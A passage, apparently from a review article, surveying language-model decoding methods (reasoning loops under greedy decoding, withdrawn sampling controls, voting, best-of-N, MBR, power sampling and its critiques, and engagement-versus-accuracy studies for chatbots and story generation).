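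The researchers favour better training as the remedy. They suggest finding the points in a teacher's text that the student predicts badly and adding short hints there, though they haven't tested this.

The evidence for looping itself is strong, since it covers nine models and thousands of responses. The evidence for the mechanisms is thinner. The graph experiments show that both can produce loops, but the link to real models rests mainly on two chains of thought from one small student, and the researchers acknowledge that other forces probably contribute. (They also had to retrain the graph models after a reader found an error in how the training handled padding. The figures here are the corrected ones, and the main conclusions survived.)

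### The cost of greedy thinking in Gemini 3

Large commercial models seem less affected. *3DCodeBench* tested three Gemini 3 models on writing programs that build three-dimensional objects, such as a lobster or a bathroom sink, from a description or a set of pictures. The researchers set the thinking level to high and ran each model three times at temperatures of 0, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0.

For the two stronger models, Pro and Flash, temperatures from 0 to 1.0 gave indistinguishable results. When Pro worked from text descriptions, 69.2% of its programs ran successfully at temperature 0, 68.4% at 0.7 and 69.3% at 1.0. Flash Lite, the smallest model, did best at 0.7. Every model did worst at 2.0.

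Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), Flash Lite used about 63,000 thinking tokens per object, compared with about 4,000 at temperature 0.7. One pass through the 212 descriptions cost $20.34 instead of $2.47. Pro, however, used slightly fewer thinking tokens at 0 than at 1.0.

*3DCodeBench* doesn't report how much of Flash Lite's thinking was repetition. But loops would explain why the model did sixteen times as much thinking with no gain in quality, and the contrast with Pro fits the finding that smaller models loop more. If a model eventually stops thinking and answers anyway, comparing scores alone can miss the harm greedy search does.

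### What developers recommend

Developers of open reasoning models generally advise against very low temperatures. Pipis and colleagues note that the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* lists the developers' suggested temperatures as 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and 1.0 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

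Google recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0. It says that adjusting the temperature often helped with earlier models, but that Gemini 3's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting". The results in *3DCodeBench* support its warning against lower values for Flash Lite at temperature 0, but not for Pro. Flash Lite also did better at 0.7 than at the recommended 1.0. However, *3DCodeBench* tests modelling code, and the warning may matter more for hard mathematics.

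### The withdrawal of sampling controls

In 2026 both Google and Anthropic went further and took the controls away from developers on their newer models.

Google's change began with Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on 21 July 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both models ignore temperature, top-p and top-k. Google now describes these settings as deprecated and tells developers to remove them from their programs. Future generations will return an error if they are set. Google's product page *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the defaults as temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. The model also rejects custom frequency and presence penalties, which are commonly used to discourage repetition by making tokens less probable once they have appeared.

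With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic let developers set temperature or top-p but not both. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value return an error, and Anthropic confirms that this includes Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Developers therefore can't follow Anthropic's older advice to use a temperature near 0.0 for analytical work with these models.

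Both companies direct developers to other tools. Google suggests that developers write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, if they want more predictable output. Anthropic also recommends prompting. Developers can still control how much reasoning a model does, through a "thinking level" at Google and an "effort" setting at Anthropic. Anthropic presents effort as a trade-off between reasoning and speed, which is different from choosing between probable and varied text.

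Neither company explains why it withdrew the controls. Anthropic repeats that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, but this doesn't explain the change. Preventing the loops Google had warned about may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because a minimum temperature would have been enough for that and the companies also removed top-p and top-k. They may have decided that a model trained to reason at one setting should run at that setting. Google's remark about optimising for the default makes this a reasonable guess.

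A request to Claude Opus 5 for temperature 0 fails, so the researcher learns immediately that the setting is unavailable. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the same request but ignores the setting and samples at its defaults. Anyone comparing temperatures of 0 and 1 on that model would be running the same experiment twice, and could easily report that temperature makes no difference.

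## Drawing many answers and choosing among them

Sampling can improve accuracy if the model draws several answers and a good rule then chooses among them. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways. Step X has a probability of 0.40 and leads to the right answer 10% of the time. Steps Y (0.35) and Z (0.25) each lead to the right answer 90% of the time. Greedy search starts with X, the most probable step, and so will normally fail. A single random sample is right more than half the time:

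0.40 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.58

If the problem has only two possible answers, the majority of five samples is right about 65% of the time. This rises to about 79% with 25 samples and about 95% with 101. Y and Z are each less probable than X, but they usually lead to the same answer, and a vote adds their probabilities.

### Voting on the answer

Self-consistency, a method from 2022, applies this kind of vote to chains of thought:

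1. Sample N solutions to the same problem.
2. Extract the final answer from each.
3. Return the most common answer.

The vote estimates the answer with the highest total probability:

â = argmax_a Σ_{y ending in a} p(y | x)

The sum runs over every text y that ends in the answer a. Voting therefore looks for the most probable answer, whereas greedy search and beam search look for the most probable text.

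In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) tested a vote over 16 solutions on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. One plain sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, was right 49.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 69.0% with one sample at a temperature of 0.25, and to 78.9% with the vote.

Voting can also lower a model's accuracy. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and there is only one wrong answer, the majority of five sampled answers is right 32% of the time, and drawing more samples lowers this further. If the wrong answers were scattered over many values, the right answer would usually win the vote even at 40%.

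### Checking the answers

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers, scores each with a checker, and returns the one with the highest score. The checker might be a set of tests for a program or a second model trained to grade solutions. Best-of-N optimises the checker's score, so a right answer can win even if it comes up only once. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is right is:

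1 − (1 − p)^N

In the X/Y/Z example, a perfect checker would find a right answer among five samples 98.7% of the time, compared with 65% for a vote.

Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose 58% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts all of those but also accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Then about 87% of the accepted answers are right, since 0.58/(0.58 + 0.42 × 0.20) ≈ 0.87. Picking an accepted answer at random can't do better than that, however many answers the model draws.

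Some papers also use "best-of-N" to mean picking the sample to which the model assigns the highest probability. This needs no checker, but it has the same weaknesses as other searches for probable text.

### Choosing the most typical text

Voting needs answers that match exactly, and two translations of a long sentence rarely do. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding replaces matching with a measure of similarity, u. It looks for the text h with the highest expected similarity to the model's other possible outputs:

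ŷ = argmax_h Σ_y p(y | x) u(h, y) ≈ argmax_h (1/N) Σ_i u(h, y_i)

The version on the right is the practical one:

1. Sample N texts, y_1 to y_N.
2. Treat each text as a candidate h, and measure its similarity to all N samples.
3. Return the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose a translation model draws ten outputs. Three are empty, and the other seven are different good translations with a similarity of 0.6 to one another and 0 to the empty text. The empty output is the most common, but its average similarity to all ten outputs, including itself, is 0.30, while each good translation averages (1 + 6 × 0.6)/10 = 0.46. MBR decoding therefore returns a good translation.

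Eikema and Aziz recommended MBR decoding for translation after finding that the mode had so little probability. The choice of u determines what the method optimises. If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, MBR decoding searches for the mode. If u is 1 whenever two solutions end in the same answer, and 0 otherwise, it becomes self-consistency. Like a vote, MBR decoding keeps an error that most samples share. It also needs many comparisons, since 100 samples form 4,950 pairs.

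### Sharpening whole texts

The power distribution aims to improve a single draw, so it needs neither a vote nor a checker. It raises the probability of every complete text to a power α above 1 and rescales:

π_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ_{y'} p(y' | x)^α

When α = 1, drawing from the power distribution is plain sampling, and as α grows, the draw approaches the most probable text. A temperature of 1/α also raises each token's probability to the power α, but it rescales at every token, while the power distribution rescales only once, over whole texts.

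On the A/B/C tree, where A is the most probable first token but B begins the most probable text, the two methods prefer different first tokens:

| First token | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the total probability of the texts that begin with a token, so A gets a weight of 0.50² = 0.25 and B gets 0.40² = 0.16. The power distribution with a power of 2 squares each text's probability before adding, so A gets 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.085 and B gets 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.131. At a power of 4, the most probable text, B-B1, comes up 86% of the time, compared with 29% at the matching temperature of 0.25.

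Ji and colleagues proved that the two methods differ by one factor per token. The power distribution gives a next token v the weight:

p(v)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ_future p(future | v)^α

The first part is the temperature weight. The second, ζ, is large when the model is confident about what follows v. When the power is 2, ζ is 0.34 for A, whose probability is later split among three continuations, and 0.82 for B.

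In their toy example, a model has to compute 2 + 2. It starts by guessing 60% of the time, and is then right 55% of the time. Otherwise it starts by planning, and is then right 95% of the time. Plain sampling is therefore right 71% of the time. A temperature of 0.25 makes the model guess more often and raises accuracy only to about 74%. The power distribution with α = 4 favours planning and is right about 86% of the time.

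### Sampling from the power distribution

Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly for long texts, because the sum in its denominator covers every possible text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximated it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities. Their version works in blocks of 192 tokens:

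1. Write the next block at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the new text y' with the old text y, and accept the new one with probability A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

A = min(1, [p(y')^α × q(y | y')] / [p(y)^α × q(y' | y)])

Here q(y' | y) is the probability of proposing y' when the current text is y. The q terms correct for the rewriting step proposing some texts more often than others.

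Karan and Du wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new reasoning skills or mostly sharpens the distribution it already has. They therefore compared power sampling, with α = 4, with models trained by a reinforcement learning method called GRPO on mathematics problems:

| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
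| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling beat low temperature in all six rows, without any training. But low temperature, which needs no extra computation, provided between 60% and 80% of the improvement on MATH500. Power sampling's widest lead over GRPO was about 60 points, for Phi-3.5-mini on programming. That lead reflects the training as much as the sampler, because GRPO left the model worse at programming than the original model was with plain sampling.

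Accuracy was highest at a power of 4 and fairly stable at powers above 2. Karan and Du acknowledge that maximising probability is not necessarily best for reasoning.

Samples from the power distribution also stay varied, which is useful when a checker can pick out a correct answer. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that at least one of 16 answers to a MATH500 problem was right about 98% of the time with power sampling, while the rate for the GRPO model levelled off near 90%.

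### Faster samplers

Metropolis–Hastings is slow because each rewrite has to finish before the next can start. In tests by Azizi and colleagues, it took 16 to 28 times as long as plain sampling on MATH500.

Power-SMC, an alternative to Metropolis–Hastings, writes 64 texts in parallel at a temperature of 1/α. Each text has a weight that corrects for the difference between sampling at low temperature and sampling from the power distribution. When a few texts hold most of the weight, the method copies them and drops the others. At the end it draws one text according to the weights. Power-SMC took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as plain sampling and scored 76.1% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 74.8% for Metropolis–Hastings.

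Ji and colleagues instead estimate ζ by looking ahead. Their method considers eight candidates at a time and drafts eight continuations of each. It scored 75.8% with the same model and took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) kept Metropolis–Hastings but changed where the rewriting starts. If a proof begins with a choice between induction and contradiction, a random cut nearly always comes after that choice and only changes details. Zhou and colleagues cut where the entropy of the next token rises suddenly, which suggests a decision point. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classified 19.6% of these cuts on MATH500 as decision points, compared with 5.6% of random cuts. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 79.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 79.5%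 to 80.2% with Qwen3-8B-Base.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. For Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval at a temperature of 0.25, Karan and Du report 52.4% and Azizi and colleagues report 72.0%. Plain sampling in the *Power-SMC* tests (64.0%) scored higher than Karan and Du's power sampling (62.2%). Speeds also vary between papers. In Zhou and colleagues' own implementation, the look-ahead method was the slowest of the power samplers, taking nearly twice as long as the others.

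### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers do not sample from the power distribution. In their tests of Metropolis–Hastings, the q terms hardly mattered at high powers, so the method accepted almost any rewrite that was more probable and then got stuck. In Power-SMC, the weights became so uneven that 64 texts were soon equivalent to only about eight, and by the end the remaining texts had only six different beginnings among them. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 barely changed how probable the final texts were, although a true power sampler should produce more probable text as α rises.

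If the samplers really just pick out probable text, a simpler method should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues wrote 16 texts in parallel at a temperature of 0.25. Every 64 tokens, they kept the four most probable and copied them to replace the rest. This is close to beam search, except that it extends the texts by random draws and compares them only occasionally. They also tried plain selection, which writes complete answers and picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The results on MATH500 were:

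| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Plain selection | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Selection every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |

Selection every 64 tokens recovered 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. Plain selection recovered about half of that gain for two models and all of it for the third. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Power-SMC gained less than a point for two models and lost 1.4 points for the other. Selection every 64 tokens did worse than low-temperature sampling for all three.

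Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more faithfully. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, this gave the best score on both tests, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. For Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500. For the base Qwen model it failed completely, because the outputs became far too short. (Talwar and colleagues write that simple selection did better than this training on GPQA, but their table shows the opposite for both models.)

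They conclude that the benefit comes from selecting probable text rather than from the power distribution itself. The MATH500 results for the base Qwen model and Phi-3.5-mini support this well. The instruction-tuned model is an exception, since the more faithful method helped it most.

### When probable text is good

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that the most probable text is often empty or repetitive, but an example with round numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose the empty answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 10^40 good answers share almost all the rest, with about 10^−40 each. Plain sampling returns the empty answer about once in 10,000 draws. Power sampling with an exponent of 2 squares each probability, which gives the empty answer a weight of 10^−8 and the good answers together a weight of 10^40 × 10^−80 = 10^−40. An exact power sampler would therefore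 return the empty answer practically every time.

A method that picks the most probable of 16 samples avoids the empty answer because the samples almost never include it. A narrow beam in translation also avoids it only because the search usually misses it. The practical samplers work partly because they fall short of their target, and training a base model to get closer to that target brought the short outputs back.

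Among full-length attempts at a problem with one right answer, the more probable attempts are often more likely to be right. This qualifies the claim that probable text is poor, though the most probable of all possible texts may still be useless.

The rule has exceptions even among full-length attempts. Zhou and colleagues drew several answers at a temperature of 0.25 and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token. With Qwen3-8B-Base, this choice lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 74.4% on MATH500 and from 6.2% to 3.1% on the 2026 AIME competition. Repetition could be one cause, since text that loops has a very high average log-probability, but they did not test this.

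Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out exactly when more sharpening helps. Let P be the probability that a draw from the power distribution is right:

P(α) = Σ_right p(y)^α / Σ_all p(y)^α

The derivative of p^α with respect to α is p^α log p, so the quotient rule gives:

dP/dα = P(1 − P)(μ_right − μ_wrong)

Here μ_right and μ_wrong are the average log-probabilities of right and wrong texts under the current power distribution. Raising the power helps only while μ_right is greater than μ_wrong.

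The earlier example of eight chains of thought fails this condition. One wrong chain with a probability of 0.3 ended in "12", and seven right ones with a probability of 0.1 each ended in "15". Plain sampling is right 70% of the time, but raising the chains' probabilities to a power of 2 lowers this to 44%, and a power of 4 lowers it to 8%. A vote avoids this problem by counting how many chains reach each answer, whereas the power distribution favours individually probable chains.

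Xiao and colleagues also found that the best power varied between questions. On 20 MATH500 problems, average accuracy was 17 points lower with a power of 4 throughout than with the best power for each question. The true gap is probably smaller, because the best of five noisy scores for each question is partly luck. Their method adjusts the power for each question according to whether the answers that agree with each other are also the probable ones. It scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, it finishes with a majority vote, so its lead over methods that give a single answer is not all due to a better choice of power.

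### Making the draws different

Drawing the same answer five times wastes four draws. Best-of-K, the sampler proposed in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, tries to avoid this by changing the next-token distribution q. It adds a reward for coverage to the single-token problem:

maximise Σ_v q(v) s(v) − λ KL(q ‖ p) + β Σ_v w(v) [1 − (1 − q(v))^K]

The KL term keeps q close to the model's distribution p. The bracketed term is the chance that token v appears at least once in K draws, w(v) is the importance of covering that token, and β sets the strength of the reward.

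With K = 5, a token with a probability of 0.8 is almost certain to appear at least once, and lowering its probability to 0.7 reduces that chance by only 0.2 percentage points. Raising another token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 increases its chance of appearing from 41% to 67%. The reward therefore moves probability from the most likely token to good alternatives.

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 0.9, Best-of-K raised accuracy from 53.0% to 71.6%, while top-k sampling reached 56.2%. The gains at high temperature were about 6 points on GPQA and 15 on HumanEval. Solving the optimisation problem at every token increased the running time by about 7%, from 15.84 to 16.88 seconds.

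It isn't clear that coverage caused the improvement. Without the coverage reward, the same objective only lowers the temperature. Much of Best-of-K's gain in accuracy may therefore have come from lowering a temperature that was too high, and the gains were largest at high temperatures. Karan and Du reached 69.0% with this model and test just by setting the temperature to 0.25.

The reward also applies to only one token at a time. In *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, Ji and colleagues restate the method and define coverage for repeated draws at the same point in a text. Long answers soon diverge, so later draws usually continue from different texts.

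### Comparing methods at equal cost

Waiting time can hide a large amount of computation. Power-SMC took at most about three times as long as plain sampling on MATH500, but it wrote 64 texts to return one. Metropolis–Hastings took far longer but generated fewer tokens. Karan and Du estimate its token cost, relative to a single answer, as:

steps per block × answer length / (4 × block length) = 10 × 679 / (4 × 192) = 8.84

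The multiple grows with the length of the answer. With the same settings, a chain of thought ten times as long would use 88 times as many tokens as writing that chain once.

A user who can afford nine or more answers' worth of tokens could spend them on a simpler method. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for their version of Metropolis–Hastings. They counted the tokens it generated on each problem, including rejected rewrites, and gave best-of-N at least as many. Their low temperature was 0.2 on HumanEval and 0.25 on the other tests. Best-of-N picked the answer with the highest average log-probability:

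| Model | Test | One sample, low temperature | Best-of-N, temperature 1 | Best-of-N, low temperature | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 69.5% | 75.7% | 74.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 56.5% | 49.1% | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2026 | 6.2% | 10.4% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 77.6% | 78.2% | 74.4% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | HumanEval | 72.3% | 68.4% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
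| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2026 | 6.2% | 9.7% | 3.1% | 9.9% |

Metropolis–Hastings had the highest score in five of the six rows. Its lead over the better version of best-of-N was about 2 or 3 points in four of them and almost nothing in the fifth. These tests did not include the selection every 64 tokens that worked well for Talwar and colleagues.

They also left out majority voting, perhaps the most natural alternative for problems with a short final answer. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, a vote over 16 solutions scored 78.9% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 75.8% for their power sampler. Voting did worse with Qwen2.5-7B, at 67.0% to the sampler's 70.8%, and the two nearly tied with DeepSeek-Math-7B. Voting probably took less computation in all three cases, because the power sampler generates 64 continuations for every piece of text it keeps.

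Neither method helped DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL much, a model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. One plain sample scored 49.2% on MATH500, as did the vote, and the power sampler scored 50.2%. Ji and colleagues suggest that the training had already sharpened the distribution and left less variety to choose from.

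## Engagement, and whether it costs accuracy

In several older studies, more random decoding led to more hallucination in dialogue. This is a trade-off between accuracy and engagement, as the usual advice assumes, only if people also find the more random text more interesting.

### What counts as engagement

Researchers usually measure engagement by asking people. For *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), crowdworkers chatted with a chatbot for six turns and then rated it on eight qualities, including engagingness, interestingness and making sense. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), Roller, Dinan and colleagues instead showed people two complete conversations and asked which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. Choosing between two speakers avoids the problem that some raters score everything generously.

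A chatbot can be engaging without seeming human. The best chatbots in *What makes a good conversation?* came close to human scores for engagingness but not for humanness. At the most engaging setting, the chatbot asked a question in about 66% of its replies, compared with about 29% for people in the training conversations.

Diversity is a separate property, because it describes how much several outputs differ from one another. Someone who reads only one story can't notice it, and ten very different stories can all be dull.

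### Meena: sample first, then rank

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, describe Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Its decoding method combined sampling with optimisation:

1. Sample 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88.
2. Return the reply to which the model gives the highest probability.

A chatbot's replies to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" illustrate the benefit of sampling. The ten best replies from beam search were mostly variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, a childhood in the desert and a marine biology course in Hawaii. They were much livelier but also false, since a chatbot has never snorkelled or lived in Hawaii.

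Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific. Meena's score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Specificity matters because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" gave replies that made sense 70% of the time.

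Replies chosen as the most probable of 20 samples scored about 10 points higher than single samples. Choosing from 400 samples instead of 20 produced replies that made less sense and were only slightly more specific. The likelihood trap experiment showed the same pattern, in which moderate optimisation helped but further optimisation did harm.

Switching to top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1.0 raised the score from 72% to 74%. Even with random sampling, about a third of conversations contained repetition of earlier turns. A rule against this repetition raised the score to 79%, compared with 86% for people.

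### BlenderBot: the same search, longer replies

A wider beam can make a chatbot's replies more generic. In the university lecture *Decoding from language models*, Iyyer (2021) gives the example of replies to someone who eats mostly raw food and so saves on groceries. Greedy search produced "I love to eat healthy and eat healthy". A beam width of 3 produced "I am a nurse so I do not eat raw food", which is at least on topic. At a width of 5 the reply was a question about hobbies, and at 6 to 8 it was "What do you do for a living?" That last question is fluent, but it would fit almost any conversation and does not address what the person said.

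Roller and colleagues, at Facebook, found that much of this problem came from short replies. For their chatbot BlenderBot, they kept beam search but blocked the end-of-text token until a reply reached a minimum length. They had the 2.7-billion-parameter version talk to itself with and without the minimum, and asked people which conversations were more engaging:

| Minimum length | Preferred to no minimum |
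|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% |
| 10 tokens | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 83% |
| 40 tokens | 82% |

In conversations with people, the chatbot's replies averaged 9.5 tokens with no minimum length and 21.3 with a minimum of 20. Replies between two people averaged 18.0. People also wrote more to the chatbot when its replies were longer, averaging 16.3 tokens instead of 11.3, which may show greater interest.

With the minimum length, beam search was about as engaging as sampling. Raters split evenly between beam search and top-k sampling, and preferred Meena's sample-and-rank method over beam search by 52% to 48%. Each comparison used about 140 judgements, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. A small difference could therefore have gone unnoticed, but the result gives little support to the rule that conversation needs sampling.

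People also preferred BlenderBot to Meena by 75% to 25%. *LEGOEval* (2021) repeated this comparison with 114 judgements and got 72% to 28%. In *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* (2020), setting a minimum length of 20 for another chatbot, DialoGPT, raised its share of wins for engagingness against a newer rival from 17% to 29%.

### Matching what a person wrote

In *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs*, Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma (2024) had base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B write turns in real text-message chats and in negotiations over second-hand goods. They compared each turn with the one the person wrote, using automatic measures of politeness, negotiation, self-concept, empathy, length and meaning.

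Compared with greedy search, average similarity improved by 3.8% with a beam width of 2 and by 1.4% with a width of 4, but fell by 2.3% with a width of 6. Top-p sampling did best at p = 0.7, where similarity improved by 2.5%, but at p = 0.8 it was 5.7% worse than greedy search. Top-k sampling showed no clear trend. The researchers recommend few beams and a low p.

These differences are too small to support that advice. Top-k with k = 1 and top-p with p = 0 are both greedy search, yet they scored 1.6% and 2.4% better than the greedy baseline. For p = 0.5, the main results show an average fall of 1.8% across the two models, but the appendix reports a rise for each.

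Nobody rated how engaging the turns were. The measures also give higher scores to turns that closely match one human reply, although a conversation usually allows many good ones. On MAUVE, which avoids this problem, sampling had scored much higher than greedy search for news articles.

### The dispute over min-p

The strongest claims that a sampler improves creative writing concern min-p. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B. After they excluded participants who failed attention checks, 54 remained. Each person read three stories per setting and scored the set for quality and diversity from 1 to 10. These are the average scores, quality first, for the settings meant to give more varied stories:

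| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p consistently beat top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The original paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, which were a third of all those collected. Nguyen and colleagues later added them to the table. At temperatures of 1 and 2, min-p's lead over plain sampling was small.

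Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with each rival on both scores at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in five. Running many tests makes a chance success more likely, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by twelve. After that correction, only min-p's lead in quality over plain sampling at a temperature of 3 remained significant. They also found from the participants' written comments that more people preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

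Nguyen and colleagues had instead pooled all the settings into one test. The pool included top-p at 0.1, which had scored very badly, so the test could show that min-p was better on average but not that it was consistently better.

Min-p's developers responded with a second human study, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p outscored other methods only in settings where its own scores were below their best. A writer who wants the best stories could use a temperature of 1, where min-p had no clear advantage.

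The reanalysis is persuasive about min-p, but the original ratings also provide a useful comparison between sampling and something close to greedy search. Top-p at 0.1 usually keeps only the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, its stories scored 5.96 for quality, compared with 7.96 for plain sampling. Readers may therefore dislike nearly greedy stories. However, they rated three stories together, and reading nearly the same story three times could have lowered the score. Each setting also had only one set of three stories.

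An automatic comparison found a smaller gap. GPT-4 Turbo compared creative writing from a small model, OpenChat 3.5, with the same model's plain samples at a temperature of 1. Greedy search won 46.6% of comparisons, or 49.9% after a correction for length. Min-p at a temperature of 1.5 won 56.5%, but only 52.9% when rerun with a different random seed.

### Temperature and creativity

Studies from 2025 and 2026 generally find that moderate changes in temperature have little effect on creative quality. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B's story-quality scores differed by at most 0.07 points across temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. At least at the main setting, the model also used top-k sampling with k = 20, which limits the damage a high temperature can do. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no discernible correlation between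 temperature and convergent creativity, roughly the ability to produce ideas that fit the task.

Raising the temperature sometimes makes text slightly more novel, but style seems harder to change. *CreativityPrism* (2025) reports that temperature made little difference to short-story scores for two models, but that higher temperatures slightly improved the Creativity Index, which measures how little a text overlaps with existing writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on style in either of the two languages tested.

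The choice of model can matter more than the temperature. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), models kept much the same ranking on two word-association tests at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The ranking doesn't show whether temperature changed their scores, which could all have risen or fallen together.

Some evidence supports the idea that creative text suits a higher temperature. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimated the temperature that different kinds of text appear to have under a given model, and found about 1.1 for jokes and 0.9 for code. The difference was statistically significant, but it is far smaller than the gap in the usual advice, which is to use about 1 for creative writing and nearly 0 for analysis. The estimates also describe how predictable existing jokes are, and don't measure whether a model tells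 better ones at 1.1.

None of these newer studies provides a direct test of whether readers find a text more engaging when only the temperature changes.

### Does engagement cost accuracy?

Making a chatbot's replies more interesting can make them less sensible. In *What makes a good conversation?*, researchers added a bonus for rarity to each candidate word's score. With a moderate bonus, raters found the chatbot more engaging and a better listener, but less fluent and less sensible. In a separate comparison, people found this version more interesting than the one without the bonus 75.5% of the time. A larger bonus could produce replies such as "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

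This is the clearest evidence for a trade-off, because the same people judged both qualities in the same conversations. But a reply can make sense without being accurate, like Meena's claim about a course in marine biology.

Some decoding choices damage both accuracy and engagement, for example by causing loops, which bore readers and can stop a reasoning model from reaching an answer. *What makes a good conversation?* reports that penalising repetition across turns greatly improved a beam search chatbot on all the rated qualities, including making sense and engagingness.

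Very high temperatures can also harm both engagement and accuracy. In the automatic test by Nguyen and colleagues, top-p sampling at a temperature of 1.5, with p between 0.9 and 0.98, won at most about 2% of creative-writing comparisons. Similar settings also severely reduced a Mistral model's accuracy on school mathematics, so lowering the temperature from there would improve both the writing and the mathematics.

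In other cases, accuracy seems to fall while quality ratings barely change. With min-p at 0.05, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 moved the quality rating of Llama 3 70B's stories only from 8.02 to 7.98. For the closely related Llama 3.1 70B, the same change lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 38.6% to 33.7%. At a temperature of 3, accuracy was 23.9%, about the same as guessing among four options, while the stories still scored 7.57.

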